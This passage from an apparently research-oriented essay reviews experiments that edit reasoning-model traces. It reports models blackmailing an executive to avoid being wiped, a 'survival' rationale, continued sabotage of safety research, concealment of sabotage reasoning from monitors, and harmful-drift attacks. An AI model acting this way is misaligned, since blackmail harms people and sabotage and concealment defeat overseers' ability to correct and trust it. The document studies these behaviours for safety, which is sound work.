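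A habit of seeking the truth can't explain these returns, and neither can safety training, which should have had the opposite effect. But the order to answer wrongly or do harm stayed in the prompt, where the model could consult it at every step. This is consistent with the feedback account, because a torpedo also needs a continuing signal from the ship. It does mean that the stable element may have been the prompt rather than a target the model had taken on in any lasting way. In the medical test, the prompt even told the model to reject foreign thoughts, so the model was following instructions when it rejected the ethical sentence.

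The model's confusion further weakens the first result. In many traces, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly reconsidered which option counted as incorrect, especially on questions about which statement was *not* true. It also reported tampering in 20% of runs before anyone had edited anything. The researchers found no clear case in which it recognised that the promise of honesty had been inserted and refused to follow it.

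They conclude that models are more likely to detect edits that contradict their instructions. Models did detect these edits more often than rewording or deletion, but DeepSeek-R1 reported the pirate sentence, which contradicted nothing, about as often as the ethical one. The model may be detecting how out of place a sentence is, whether because of a conflict of goals or for another reason.

### Separating the instruction from the trace

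A robot experiment shows how to test which text sets the goal. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied a controller that reads an instruction and a camera image, writes a short reasoning trace, and then moves a simulated arm. Its ten tasks share one scene, so only the text determines which task to do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

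| Instruction | Trace | Change in success on the original task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −20.8 |
| Wrong | Right | −38.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −85.8 |

When the instruction was wrong, a correct trace restored 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost, and success rose on all ten tasks. The trace could therefore direct the robot to a target that conflicted with the instruction, although the robot did better when the instruction was right and the trace was wrong. Most of the substitute names belonged to objects that were not in the scene, so the robot often could not have carried out the wrong task and may have relied on the other text instead. The researchers also supplied a new correct trace every ten steps, which is more like a steady signal than a single edit.

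The medical test could use the same design. An experimenter would keep the half-finished harmful plan and the ethical sentence but remove the instruction to do harm from the prompt. If the model still returned to the plan, its own trace would be enough to sustain the target. If it gave sound advice, the target had depended on the prompt.

### Targets that nobody assigned

A model may also return to a tendency that no prompt gave it. Wang and colleagues asked models about preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, where no answer was right and none was assigned. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time, which left 652 of 1,527 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. When they inserted reasoning that leaned towards the other option, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from that option in 48.6% of trials. In each of the eight models, the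 odds that the model ended up against the inserted reasoning were between 6.5 and 32 times higher when that reasoning opposed its usual choice than when it supported that choice.

The model may have just answered the question afresh, which would look like persistence towards a target it already had. The question was still in the context, and a model that reconsiders it will tend to give its usual answer, just as a model that rereads the puzzle will tend to get 64. The inserted reasoning was also deliberately unfinished and hedged, so the model could easily turn back from it. A preference for indie games is also a poor stand-in for a goal, because it affects very little of what a model does.

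### Plans that return and reasons that do not

Macar and colleagues examined a more consequential goal, an AI agent's survival. They adapted a fictional scenario in which an agent called Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models often respond by blackmailing Kyle, and their traces contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival." To test whether such statements lead to the blackmail, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces from each of four open reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and drew 100 continuations at every sentence.

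Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique in *Thought Anchors* and applied it to ten hard mathematics problems. They found that sentences that set out a plan or express doubt changed the final answer more than sentences that calculate. Calculations often follow from an earlier plan, so replacing one tends to produce the same calculation again.

To measure how much a sentence S matters, the researchers compare two sets of continuations. One set keeps S. In the other, the model writes something else at that point, and they count only the continuations whose new sentence differs from S in meaning. They sort the outcomes into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and compute

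importance(S) = Σ p′(a) · log[p′(a) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the share of outcome a with S in place and p′(a) is its share without S. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. To give a sense of scale with only two outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 60% to 57% gives about 0.002, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives about 0.18.

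After a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea again a few lines later, which would hide the effect of the removal. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure each sentence's resilience, the number of removals it takes before the model stops restating the idea. A stricter importance score uses the same formula but takes p′ only from continuations in which the idea never reappears.

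Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four removals. Their strict importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is mostly rationalisation, and that the decision comes from spotting the leverage over Kyle and planning to use it.

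The result for plans follows partly from how the measure is defined. If a sentence proposes to threaten Kyle and nothing like it appears later in the trace, the run is unlikely to end in a threat. A plan may also keep reappearing because the emails about the affair and the 5 p.m. deadline are still in the prompt, so the model can work it out again each time.

In these traces, the means were persistent, but the stated end, self-preservation, was easy to remove. A simple account of goals predicts the opposite, since something that pursues survival should hold on to that end and be flexible about the means. But an end can have an effect without appearing in the text, which is why Macar and colleagues say that their null result is not definitive. A better test would look at what replaces the blackmail. If runs without the plan turn to whistleblowing, deception or an appeal to management, the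 model is finding other ways to avoid the wipe, which would be plasticity. If they turn to acceptance, avoiding the wipe was probably not the target. The importance score does not distinguish between these outcomes because it counts both as change.

### Does it matter who would have written the edit?

Macar and colleagues also tried to steer the models away from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause. Some edits were off-policy, meaning that the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. These included sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different context. For on-policy edits, they had the model continue many times from the chosen point and picked one of the resulting sentences that expressed the intended meaning.

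Off-policy edits mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail. On-policy edits had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the edit. The model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of on-policy ones, but it shifted its plan about equally often after both (64.7% and 67.4%). Many of the shifts after a handwritten sentence apparently did not last.

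The on-policy sentences may simply have been better arguments. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to anything, whereas a sentence the model wrote for that spot can identify one particular idea as speculative. Either way, the promise of honesty and the ethical sentence in the informal study were both handwritten. If a model carries on past such a sentence, the sentence may have been easy to ignore, and the model may not be strongly committed to its target.

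Handwritten text sometimes has a strong effect. According to *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), starting the trace with a reminder such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" helped models follow instructions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B met all the constraints in a prompt 6.65 percentage points more often. Text about being a safe assistant raised refusals of unsafe requests by up to 40 points, so an insertion can also override the user's request. Perhaps handwritten text works best when it agrees with the prompt or with the model's training, whereas the promise of honesty went against the prompt.

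The pattern also differs on mathematics problems, where Macar and colleagues found that models ignored 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of on-policy ones. This objection may therefore apply less to planted errors in mathematics than to edits to a decision.

### A gradual pull

These edits are all abrupt, but Macar and colleagues also studied a gradual one. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the model gave the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they chose one trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

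They then removed the hint from the prompt but kept the first part of the trace, and drew 100 continuations. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have biased many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. Hinted traces contained "Wait" 30% less often.

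This test adds a control that the informal study lacked. The prompt no longer favoured the wrong answer, so only the trace could steer the model towards it, yet the model did not reliably return to the right answer. The questions were unusual, because hints of this kind fail more than 80% of the time. Even so, a model that quickly rejects the equation "500 + N = 9N + 12" may follow a long run of slightly biased steps, none of which is clearly wrong.

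### Training a return to safety

Without special training, reasoning models often follow an unsafe start to their reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 313 harmful requests and started their traces with 200 words by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the least safe model they tested. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B.

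Peng and colleagues then used such starts in reinforcement learning. For half of the safety-related training prompts, they began the trace with reasoning towards the wrong response, either complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The reward depended mainly on the final answer, so a model that followed the start received less reward. The table compares three versions of R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

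| Version | Safe answers after an unsafe start (%) | Safe answers to disguised harmful requests (%) | Helpfulness on harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with flawed starts | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |

The new behaviour also survived repeated disturbance. Peng and colleagues inserted the unsafe start, let the model recover, then told it to begin again and inserted the same start. After three rounds, the model trained on flawed starts still gave safe answers 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they trained on safe starts instead, the model did worse than one trained without inserted starts, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing from the start it was given.

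Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that starts borrowed from another model cover too few of the ways a model goes wrong. In their method, a separate program checks the model's own traces during training and marks where they first become unsafe. The model then practises continuing from those points. On one set of disguised requests, the share of safe answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 56.0% to 95.1%. Training on borrowed starts reached 80.2%, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning at 82.8%.

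Slow drift remained difficult for the models. Zhang and colleagues used an attack that gradually inserts a harmful aim into harmless-looking reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave safe answers 10.5% of the time after training on borrowed starts and 37% after training on its own lapses. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rates were 2% and 23.5%.

Some systems recover without any training of the model. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, had a second model score the trace as it grew and insert "Wait, think safely" when the score fell too low. In one model, the attack success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7%, and intervening within the first three steps was usually enough. The reasoning model could evidently produce safe answers, but the second model detected the deviation and the inserted words stated the goal, so any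 goal-directed behaviour here belongs to the two models together.

### Does a trained return show that a model has values?

Peng and colleagues used the same procedure to teach a return to refusal after a compliant start and a return to helping after an initial refusal. The procedure does not depend on the target being good, so rewarding harmful answers would presumably teach a model to return to harm after an ethical start. The return therefore shows which target the reward favoured. Even when that target is good, the return is not evidence that the model would have chosen it for itself.

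That doesn't make the behaviour superficial, since people also acquire values through upbringing. It matters more how far the return extends beyond the cases that training covered. Peng and colleagues' model also resisted kinds of attack that were absent from its training, so it had learned more than a memorised response to one kind of opening. When the harmful request took the form of a programming exercise, for example, it gave safe answers 84.8% of the time, against 63.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The low scores under gradual drift, however, suggest that the model doesn't care about avoiding harm, because a model that did should not depend so heavily on how abruptly the harmful aim appears. Another possible explanation for those scores is that the model failed to recognise the harm, which would be a lack of skill.

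Stronger models rarely continue a harmful course, but the reason is hard to establish. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude models a history of reasoning and actions that had begun to sabotage a research task. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. None of the models started sabotage unprompted.

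A model might abandon the sabotage because it objects, recognises that the history is not its own, or suspects a test. All four models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the harmful histories, but the test had no harmful histories that the model had really produced for comparison, so some of those denials may have been a reaction to the content. When Mythos Preview did continue sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, its output concealed the reasoning in its trace in 65% of cases. Counting safe-looking final answers as recoveries could therefore include cases of concealment.
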